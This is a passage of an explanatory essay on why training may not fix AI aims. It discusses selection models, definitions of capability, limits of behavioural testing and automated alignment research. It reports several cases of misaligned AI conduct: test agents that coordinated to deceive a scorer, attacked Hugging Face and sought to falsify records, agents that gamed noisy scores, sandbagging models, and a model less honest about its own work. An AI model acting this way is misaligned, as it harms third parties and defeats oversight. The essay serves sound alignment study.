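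In its strictest form, this works like Bayes's rule. Suppose the model starts out treating a careful assistant as 1,000 times more probable than a malicious one, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely to write insecure code without being asked. Each example of insecure code then shifts the odds toward the malicious assistant by a factor of ten. After three examples the two characters are equally probable, and after six the malicious one is 1,000 times more probable. Now suppose each request explicitly asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security. Both characters would comply, so the examples leave the odds unchanged. This matches experiments in which models trained on the same insecure code, but with requests of this kind, did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues think the strict form is probably too strong, but the example shows why the effect of training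 on the same answers can depend on what the requests asked for.

If the persona selection model is right, post-training selects among the characters found in human writing rather than among all the programs that fit. The hazy counting argument, which relies on there being many ways to become a schemer, would then need a different count, based on how readily the training text suggests a scheming assistant. That text contains many stories about machines that turn on their makers. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which experimenters started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model gave the goal as making paperclips. It's hard to see what in post-training would have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

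Because the selection starts from human writing, developers can also influence it by changing the text. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tice and colleagues added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly or well to the pretraining text, and the finished assistants behaved worse or better accordingly. This supports the persona selection model more directly than any single odd remark from a chatbot, because the researchers changed which characters were available for post-training to select.

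The model would be wrong, or at least badly incomplete, if a language model consistently pursued an aim that no character in its training text would have. Such aims are possible in principle. Networks have learned chess and Go from random weights by reinforcement learning alone, so their aim of winning didn't come from human characters. Marks and colleagues therefore looked at what fully trained models do outside conversations, where the assistant character doesn't appear. The models mostly continue the text, as a base model would. Given a request for a poem about cats, without the usual conversation format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the request as if it were part of a computer file.

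Post-training can also affect text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In one test, a user tells the assistant that it will get a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, tosses the coin, and stops just before announcing the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, its base model gave both outcomes about equal probability, so the preference came from post-training. Marks and colleagues don't think results like this settle whether the network has aims of its own, separate from the assistant character's.

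When an assistant behaves as no person would, for example by confirming that 3 + 5 = 8 and then denying it, they suggest that the network has failed to portray the character correctly. That is plausible for arithmetic. But if strange behaviour can always count as a bad performance, nothing can refute the theory, so its defenders need to specify in advance which strange behaviour would count against it. Their account does include one useful prediction, that the theory may become less accurate as developers scale up post-training. They had not noticed this during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal.

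### Selecting a motivation

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in late 2025, starting from the reward instead of the training text. In broad terms, training strengthens whatever motivations produce behaviour that scores well. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses the main difficulty, that different motivations can produce the same behaviour in training and lead to radically different results once people are using the system.

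A model that writes software might be motivated to make the user's program work, to make it pass the developers' tests, or to remain in use so that it can pursue some other plan later. If the tests are perfect, all three motivations lead to the same code and the same reward. If some of the tests are faulty, a model motivated to pass them receives more reward than one motivated to make the program work.

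Small differences of this kind compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's motivation to make the program work starts out 1,000 times stronger than its motivation to pass the tests, and that faulty tests strengthen the second relative to the first by 1% in each round of training. The two would be equally strong after about 700 rounds. Without faulty tests, the ratio would stay at 1,000 to 1.

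The behavioural selection model therefore reduces the space of programs differently from the persona selection model, by grouping programs according to their motivations and ranking the motivations by the reward their behaviour earns. It does not explain where the motivations' starting strengths come from. For a language model, the characters in its pretraining text are an obvious source, so the two accounts complement each other. Explaining emergent misalignment requires something like the persona account, since bad car advice earns the same score whether or not the model is also willing to recommend robbing a bank. The behavioural account is better suited to long reinforcement learning with faulty tests, because repeated rewards can overcome what the model started with.

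A motivation that kept growing while training consistently penalised the behaviour it produced would be strong evidence against the behavioural selection model. Finding one requires measuring motivations independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain, and features like the toxic persona are only a first attempt at this. The follow-up post also notes an important omission, the effect of reflection. A system that thinks about its own aims may change them for reasons that reward did not shape.

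The accounts also lead to different advice. If characters matter most, developers should examine the stories and examples they train on. If reward matters most, the effect of better stories will fade under long training, so developers should fix their tests first. An experiment could vary both the stories and the faulty tests, and measure how much of the stories' effect remains as reinforcement learning continues.

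### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Each agent had to break into a supplied program through one specified weakness. During the tests, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises examining what the agents had done. One of them was Ajeya Cotra, who had used Tic-Tac-Toe to explain training as a search. The three researchers published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

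The tests' designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. An agent given one of these programs can't both follow its instructions and get a passing score, so the tests accidentally included an experiment on which of the two it aims for. Langosco and colleagues separated two aims in a similar way when they moved the coin.

Many agents with impossible tasks tried to score well anyway. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out the expected answers, but they had concluded from a published description of the tests that the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. Hundreds of agents then worked together on ways to deceive the scorer, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, the attack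 seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked, not at stealing answers. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had.

Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research on cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. At least 20% of the agents whose records METR examined showed a clear interest in falsifying those records. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to deceive the scorer, not people.

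This seems to fit the behavioural selection model, since reinforcement learning rewards high scores and these agents went to great lengths to get one. But agents that were running out of time sometimes tried risky experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this, although many of the volunteers believed that they had little left to lose. The behaviour is consistent with the persona account, since loyalty to comrades is a common theme in human writing. It may also have a simpler explanation. One researcher told METR that these agents had been trained in certain cases to collaborate with other agents, but METR did not investigate whether this explained their behaviour.

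The agents in this incident misbehaved in order to pass the task in front of them, and stated this aim in their reasoning. This isn't scheming as Carlsmith defines it, because they weren't behaving well now in order to gain power later, but it is direct evidence for the third premise. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and METR understands that nobody had built this model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. Most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, although OpenAI had turned off its safeguards against hacking for the tests. This single clear case is enough to show that capable models from a leading developer's own training can put a passing score ahead of their instructions and of other people's property.

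The incident doesn't establish how often this happens. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and most of the records it gave METR came from a search for agents that had used the main message board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some time before the attack, more than 90% joined in, but they had already found the board and read what others were writing there. They were also copies of two models influencing one another, so 700 participants are much closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones. At least one agent refused, calling the activity malicious.

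The records in the investigation were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The researchers found many mistakes in the agents' work and could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. But METR also says that it chose some of the wording partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. Another LessWrong reader thought that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation.

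The largest gap in what is known about the July incident is its cause. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers trained some copies of a model on right answers and otherwise identical copies on wrong ones, so they could attribute the difference in behaviour to the training. The July incident has no such comparison. Nobody knows whether the same model would have behaved this way if every task had been solvable, if the agents had been unable to communicate, or if its last months of training had gone differently. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

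According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants a fuller inquiry to establish whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months. The obvious first step would be to give the same tasks to versions of the model saved before and after the suspect training. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted research access to it, so outsiders can't make that comparison without OpenAI's permission.

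## How capability should be defined

In the July incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated and attacked another company, yet many of them never did what their instructions asked. Whether such agents count as highly capable depends on how we define capability. The argument from program space also depends on that definition, because its third premise is that good performance does not single out the systems that share human aims, and the definition determines what counts as good performance.

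Capability can't be defined as sophisticated computation. If the Principle of Computational Equivalence is true, rule 30's computation is as sophisticated as a brain's, yet it produces only a pattern of black and white cells. A useful definition should explain what rule 30 lacks. It should also apply sensibly to an agent that cheats. Suppose somebody asks an agent to make a slow program run faster, and the agent alters the clock that times the program. The recorded time drops almost to zero, and the agent gets full marks.

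### Usefulness to people

Wolfram draws no line between intelligence and ordinary computation. He once assumed that brains contained a special ingredient, "a transistor of intelligence", that ordinary computation lacked. Around 1980 he therefore thought that a question-answering machine would need a brain-like core before it could be given knowledge. His later work on simple programs convinced him that there was no such ingredient, and he says this led him to build Wolfram|Alpha, which answers questions by ordinary computation. By 2009 it could answer all the reference-library questions that characters put to a computer in the 1957 film *Desk Set*. This is good evidence that answering factual questions requires no special ingredient, but it leaves open whether other tasks do.

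On this view, what people call capability is the part of computation that serves their purposes. Rule 30 is then a capable source of random numbers and little else. An elaborate system can also be less useful than a simple one. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour, then had it continue new patterns. It did well where the pattern was simple but got only the rough outline right where it was complicated. A few lines of code that apply the automaton's rule get every cell right, so they are more capable for this purpose.

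The agent that altered the clock is useless to the owner of the slow program but very useful to anyone looking for weaknesses in the timing test. Both verdicts seem right. But the definition gives no way to measure capability, and it excludes the systems that worry people most. A machine that was extremely good at achieving something nobody wanted would serve no human purpose, so it wouldn't count as capable.

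### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted to define intelligence without reference to people. They collected definitions by psychologists and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they describe an agent that repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and pays the agent a dollar if it has guessed the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

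The universal intelligence of an agent π is a weighted sum of its results in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

*V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and Legg and Hutter cap this total at 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so the weight halves with each extra bit of description, as in the universal prior.

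Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score on this measure because chess has a fairly long description and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher, because it makes some progress in many simple environments.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity because infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, and because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. People who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection is reasonable, since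 a doctor's next patient is not more likely to have a disease just because a short program could describe it.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute *K*. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the ranking of agents depends on the reference machine, the universal machine that runs the programs, because the programs' lengths depend on it. Approximating the score doesn't solve this deeper problem.

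Their construction starts with an environment in which the agent's first move determines all its rewards. One move brings the maximum reward forever, and the other brings nothing. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment's program is so short that the environment receives 99.9% of the total weight. All the other environments share the remaining 0.1%, which is equivalent to making each of their programs about ten bits longer. An agent that happens to make the right first move scores above 0.999, while an agent that makes the other move scores below 0.001, however intelligently it acts afterwards.

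Leike and Hutter use constructions of this kind to show that AIXI, an idealised agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score almost zero on another, and that an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. A bad choice of machine causes a predictor only a limited number of extra mistakes, but an agent's score is a weighted sum, and changing the machine changes the weights and can reverse a ranking. Leike and Hutter report that the most notable attempt to define a "natural" reference machine failed, and that requiring a short translation to some standard machine only moves the choice to the standard.

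Rule 30 can be treated as an agent if its centre column serves as a list of moves. This agent ignores every observation and reward, so on an ordinary reference machine it would probably do about as badly as one that moves at random. But the theorem covers every computable policy, including this one, so there is a reference machine on which rule 30 is nearly the most intelligent agent possible.

The cheating agent shows a different weakness. In this framework, the environment supplies the rewards, and the rewards define the goal. If altering the clock earns the full reward, it counts as the correct solution, and an agent that improved the program instead would score no higher. The definition therefore can't classify altering the clock as cheating within that environment. The two agents' sums could still differ because of other environments in which no agent can reach the clock.

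### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from outcomes. Rank all possible outcomes by how much a system prefers them, then ask how likely it would be, without any optimisation, for something at least as good to happen as what did happen:

optimisation power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the actual one)

Suppose a system's goal is to have 20 switches up. Random settings would achieve this once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 tries, so success scores 20 bits. If one switch is down, 21 arrangements are at least as good as the result, which scores 15.6 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes, which scores two bits.

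The cheating agent shows that an agent's measured optimisation power depends on how outcomes are ranked. Suppose that only one random alteration in 1,048,576 would reduce the recorded time as much as the agent did. The agent has exerted 20 bits of optimisation power if outcomes are ranked by how low the recorded time is, but none if they are ranked by how fast the program runs, because the program is as slow as before and doing nothing would have guaranteed the same result.

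An observer has to supply the ranking, and one who chooses it to fit the outcome can make any system look powerful. The observer could say, for example, that rule 30 prefers exactly the centre column it produces. The odds of matching the first 30 cells by chance are about one in a billion, so they would count as 30 bits, and a million cells would count as a million bits. Yudkowsky considers the same move with 30 coin tosses that give a random-looking string. He answers that ascribing preferences to a system makes sense only if it shortens the description of what happens, which it doesn't for rule 30.

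For a real AI system, the observer must infer first the ranking and then the system's power from the same behaviour. In Yudkowsky's account, the observer uses some of the evidence to establish that there is an optimiser at all, some to identify what it wants, and some to estimate its strength. This is useful only if it improves predictions of the remaining evidence. A single altered clock is too little evidence, because it fits an agent that wants low recorded times, one that wants praise, and one that misunderstood its instructions. An observer could learn more by locking the clock and watching what the agent does next.

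The probabilities also have to come from somewhere. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same outcome is worth more bits in the desert. Calculating how many more requires knowing what would have happened by default, and the commenter thought working that out was practically the whole problem. A follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures*, lists desirable properties for such a measure and shows that no measure can have them all.

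Bits also measure how rare a result is, which can differ greatly from how hard it is to achieve. Under *Measuring Optimization Power*, a commenter compared two ways of writing ten million binary digits. Only two such strings alternate between 0 and 1 throughout, so producing one is worth 9,999,999 bits, though a child could do it. Far more strings would play as a pleasant song, so a song is worth fewer bits but takes much more skill. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string looks easy only to someone who sees the pattern, and would be hard to find by trying strings at random. That is true, but seeing the pattern is much of what people mean by capability. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account. He could then achieve more than Einstein without being any cleverer than before.

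Yudkowsky distinguishes intelligence from optimisation power. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires a system to hit small targets in many fields without wasting resources. This definition leaves open how to measure efficiency.

### Efficiency at learning something new

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made efficiency central in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill at any one task is a poor sign of intelligence, he argued, because developers can buy it. They can build the solution into the system, as chess programmers did, or supply so many examples that hardly any situation is new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, a system's credit for a task is

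generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

where the difficulty reflects how far the test departs from what the system has already met. If two systems reach the same skill and one needed a hundred times as much knowledge and practice, it gets a hundredth of the credit. Chollet measures these quantities by the length of programs, so his definition shares some of the difficulties of Legg and Hutter's. It has the advantage of restricting the comparison to a stated range of tasks.

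Rule 30 gets no credit under Chollet's formula, because its rule never changes and it can't acquire a skill. This is the cleanest of the five verdicts on rule 30, since it requires no special reference machine or guess about a goal. The cheating agent scores higher than one might like. If it had never seen the test before and discovered within a few attempts that it could access the clock, it learned something new very quickly. Whether it learned the skill being tested depends on whether the task was to lower the recorded time or to speed up the program, and Chollet's formula takes the task as given.

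In practice, the hardest part of defining capability is deciding what counts as part of the system. ARC-AGI-3, part of a series of tests that Chollet began, is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer's models. The other used features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the record of earlier events available to it when it chooses its next move.

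Under Chollet's formula, a harness that contained hints about the games would count as prior knowledge, so its contribution should be subtracted from the score. It is less clear whether this applies to better record-keeping, since people aren't penalized for taking notes. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare models, which is sensible because every model then has the same setup. The 99.9% score is more relevant to what Astra could do with a determined user.

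### What evaluators can bring out

Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities work with a definition built around such a user. They ask what a model can do after somebody has made a reasonable effort to get the best out of it. This effort, called elicitation, includes better prompts, tools, several attempts at each problem and further training. The definition can be written as

capability at budget *b* = the best score that any elicitation costing at most *b* can produce

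The elicitation budget is essential to the definition. Without any elicitation, one clumsy prompt can make a strong model look weak, but with an unlimited budget, elicitation becomes ordinary training. A developer could fine-tune almost any large network on the answers to a thousand exam questions until it got every one right, or train it from scratch the way a stronger model was trained. Two networks with the same architecture would then have the same "capability", whatever their starting weights, because training could replace those weights.

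Simple programs raise the same problem. A suitable starting row could be said to "elicit" chess from rule 110, but writing a chess program into the row would exceed a sensible budget. On a small budget, one can elicit a stream of apparently random digits from rule 30.

Experiments can partly answer how large the budget needs to be. Researchers have trained models to hide an ability, so that they know what there is to find. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the full ability without the password, and training on one kind of task could also unlock others. Elicitation should need far fewer examples than teaching, because a handful of examples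 can't contain a whole skill. If performance jumps after training on a handful, most of the skill must already have been in the weights.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) turned this into a contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. "Sandbagging" means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which hid abilities, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Tests based only on the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Further training worked much better, and a single correct demonstration was enough to restore full performance. But the same training sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

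That last problem matters little for estimating danger, because a model that becomes dangerous after one demonstration is dangerous whether it was hiding the ability or had misunderstood the question. The larger uncertainty is whether models that learned on their own to hide an ability would reveal it as easily as models that researchers trained to hide one over a fairly short time. Reinforcement learning, for example, might not bring the ability out, because it can strengthen a good answer only if the model sometimes produces one. If a model gave its best answer once in a million attempts, 100,000 attempts would miss it about nine times out of ten.

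A cheating agent creates the opposite uncertainty, because its score is high but it may lack the ability being tested. METR faced this problem in June 2026, when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

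The low estimate comes from counting cheating as failure, and the high one from counting it as success. Neither assumption can be right for every run. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case the low estimate is too low, or it might have cheated because it was stuck, in which case the high estimate includes work it couldn't do. METR does not consider these results robust, and had already warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Even so, the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and that gap is far too large to blame on task difficulty alone. Most of it comes from not knowing what the model would have done if it had tried to do what it was asked.

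Evaluators could also use elicitation to measure how much of a score depends on known loopholes, by closing them and running the same tasks again. The result would still depend on how hard the model tries, but it would at least separate the ability to speed up a program from the ability to exploit the timer.

### Whether capability and alignment come apart

All of these definitions take the standard of success from outside the system, whether from human purposes, a reward, a preference ordering or the rules of a test. This lets us define capability and alignment separately. A system's capability for some aim is how well it would do if it pursued that aim, and its alignment concerns which aims it does pursue. The agent that altered the clock is good at lowering recorded times and has an aim its owner didn't intend. We don't know how good it is at speeding up programs, because it never tried.

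Measuring the two separately is much harder, as an extreme case from Leike and Hutter illustrates. An agent that understands every environment perfectly but always chooses the actions with the lowest expected reward receives the lowest possible intelligence score, well below that of an agent that moves at random. Yet getting the lowest score is exactly as difficult as getting the highest, because the same behaviour would earn the highest score if the environments replaced every reward *r* with 1 − *r*. The agent's low score is therefore due to its aim rather than a lack of ability.

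Such an extreme agent would at least be easy to recognise. A chess player who loses every game in the fewest possible moves clearly understands chess, because beginners don't blunder so consistently. A grandmaster who carefully imitates a mediocre player reveals much less about their skill. In Yudkowsky's terms, an observer must then infer both what the system wants and how powerful it is from a single record of behaviour. Elicitation helps by changing the system's incentives or its weights, which gives the observer a second record.

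Capability and alignment also overlap where a task requires understanding what someone wants. To speed up a program for someone, an agent has to understand that the person wants a faster program, not a lower reading on a clock. An agent that doesn't understand this is less capable in an ordinary sense, and making it more capable should fix the problem. If it understands this and alters the clock anyway, it has an alignment problem. Many of the agents in the July incident had this second problem, since they described the attack as outside their task in their own reasoning.

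The choice of definition therefore affects how strong the third premise is. If capability means a high score, systems that cheat successfully count as capable, and it follows almost immediately that capable systems need not share their developers' aims. If capability means usefulness to people, a system that is powerful in pursuit of something nobody wants would not count as capable. Defining capability relative to an aim, and leaving the aim open, avoids both results. Experiments like the one in which researchers moved the coin can then test whether training that makes a system good at reaching many goals also makes it pursue the intended one.

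## What follows for aligning AI systems

If a good score does not fully determine a system's aims, developers can test candidates and reject the bad ones, change the training so that bad ones become rarer, inspect the finished network, or rely less on search. Testing is the most common response, and simple arithmetic shows how much it can help.

### How much a passed test proves

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 candidate systems have the wanted aims. All 100 pass a behavioural test, and so do 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 systems. The probability that a system that passes has the wanted aims is therefore 100/1,099, or about 9%. If 50,000 of the candidates had the wanted aims instead, all of them would pass along with 500 of the others, and the probability would be about 99%.

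The test multiplies the odds by 100 in both cases, so the odds after the test depend on the odds before it. The dispute over counting arguments therefore matters in practice, because two people who disagree about the starting share can see the same test result and reasonably disagree about releasing the system.

A second test helps only if it catches wrong candidates that the first one missed. If it lets through 1% of them, regardless of how they passed the first, the probability of having a right candidate rises from 9% to about 91%. But if they are schemers that passed the first test by recognising it and behaving well, they will probably recognise the second one too. The probability then stays near 9%, and more behavioural tests won't raise it if the schemers pass those as well.

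Developers can also estimate how often a system fails without determining what it aims at. Suppose it passes 3,000 independent trials in a row. If it failed 0.1% of the time, the chance of passing them all would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At a million tasks a day, that still allows almost 1,000 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. And if the 3,000 trials are really 30 scenarios with small changes of wording, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would only limit the rate to about 10%.

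The limit applies only to situations like those in the sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible environment. In addition to running fixed tests, the company therefore monitors real use and has AI agents keep altering a task until the model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This search can't give a failure rate because it doesn't sample at random, but it can find failures that 3,000 ordinary trials would miss.

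OpenAI also compared models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in real use. Models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what the researchers expected. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests are useful for ranking models. They are less useful for predicting how often a model will misbehave, and a ranking is little help in predicting a rare deception that none of the tests provoked.

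### When developers select on the test

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that, compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The tests caught these problems before release. OpenAI now hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and produce later GPT-6 models from it, which raises the question of what passing the tests would prove about those models.

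If each attempt is a fresh draw and the test results don't influence the training, a pass is as strong evidence as it was before. But someone who keeps drawing will eventually get a pass. If each candidate with the wrong aims has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 such candidates passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A test loses much more of its value when systems are trained to pass it. If training raises the share of wrong candidates that pass from 1% to 50%, passing only doubles the odds that a candidate has good aims. If 1 in 1,000 candidates had good aims to begin with, 0.2% of those that pass do, and if half did, 67% of those that pass do. Training on the test may also make good aims more common, which is why developers do it. The outcome depends on whether training improves aims faster than it teaches systems to pass, and developers can't tell which is happening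 from the test score because both raise it.

Reading AI agents' written reasoning is a check that developers could easily spoil in this way. METR's investigators relied largely on that reasoning to learn what the agents in the July incident intended. OpenAI's report *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* warns that if rewards depend on the reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT), models may learn to write misleading reasoning. Developers therefore have to leave some bad reasoning unpunished to keep seeing it.

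### Automated researchers

In the largest recent experiment in selecting on tests, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), AI agents did the selecting. Chen, Wen and Kirchner took ten known failures, including deception, flattery and power seeking, and for each one chose a small open model that showed it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, looked at the score and tried again.

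The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, they measured the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left at least one benchmark unimproved. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers used a further benchmark, hidden from the agents, to choose among the leading methods. They then ran a separate audit called Petri, in which one language model invents scenarios and tries to draw misbehaviour out of another.

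In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the leading method improved the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the chosen methods improved on the original model in almost all of the Petri audits. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which is consistent with the coin game, where generalisation depended on varied training levels. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers closed 20%. The 28 human researchers were at a disadvantage, because they had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result.

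Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a typical random error of two percentage points, the best-scoring one would look about five points better than it really was. Some agents tried to exploit this noise. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method.

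The check for side effects rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but it could miss drops as large as 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. The data set behind that result had only about 2,400 examples. This is impressive, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet was optimising the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

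Tests already existed for all these failures. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers research that is harder to check, and argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The testing arithmetic also applies to research papers, because the errors that remain are the ones that passed review. Reading everything more carefully may not be practical. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes, and researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions.

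In earlier work on automated researchers, Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck is moving from proposing ideas to designing measures that agents can optimize without overfitting. That seems right, and it means people still have to do the most difficult part of the problem.

### Changing what training selects from

In the arithmetic above, raising the starting share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 11 helps as much as the test did. It also helps against candidates that would fool a test. One way to raise the share is through the training text, as Tice and colleagues did with their descriptions of well-behaved AI systems.

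The automated researchers' methods suggest that useful material is often already in the model. The researchers were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour, and 74% of their methods built training data partly from the target model's own answers. To reduce flattery, nearly all the methods had the model produce answers that didn't give in to the user, then trained it on those answers. This fits Gan and Isola's finding that small changes to a pretrained model's weights can produce many different behaviours.

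Developers can also stop rewarding the wrong thing. If impossible tasks like those in the July incident get into training, they give an advantage to a motivation to pass. Developers can remove that advantage by repairing the tasks, even if they can't detect the motivation.

Today's language models do a limited amount of computation before each word, so they have to write down much of a long plan, where a monitor can read it. An architecture that let them reason at length in internal numbers might make them more capable, but a monitor could no longer read their plans this way.

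Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant details of a prompt change, can strengthen bad tendencies the model already has. A larger difficulty is that nobody can measure what share of the possible programs had the intended aims before a change to training. Developers can see that the change improved behaviour, but not whether it raised that share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 11 or from one half to nearly all.

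### What Rice's theorem forbids

Inspecting the program itself could avoid the problem of systems that behave well only when tested. People sometimes object that this is mathematically impossible, citing a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly tell for every program whether it has that property.

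Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program will ever send out your password. For any program *P*, we could write a program *Q* that runs *P* without letting it send anything, then sends the password if *P* stops. Running the checker on *Q* would tell us whether *P* stops. Turing showed that no algorithm can determine this for every *P*, so the perfect checker can't exist.

The theorem allows a checker that labels some programs "safe" and all others "unknown", and a cautious developer can refuse to run the unknown ones. Compilers already reject some harmless programs because they can't confirm that those programs use their data correctly. The theorem also allows engineers to write a program so that a proof about it is easy to find.

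Rice's theorem doesn't rule out verifying what a language model does in a single pass. A pass always stops after a fixed number of steps, and the number of possible inputs is finite, so in principle a computer could check every one. In practice there are too many, since a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 fragments. An agent that runs indefinitely and keeps unlimited notes is closer to the programs the theorem covers.

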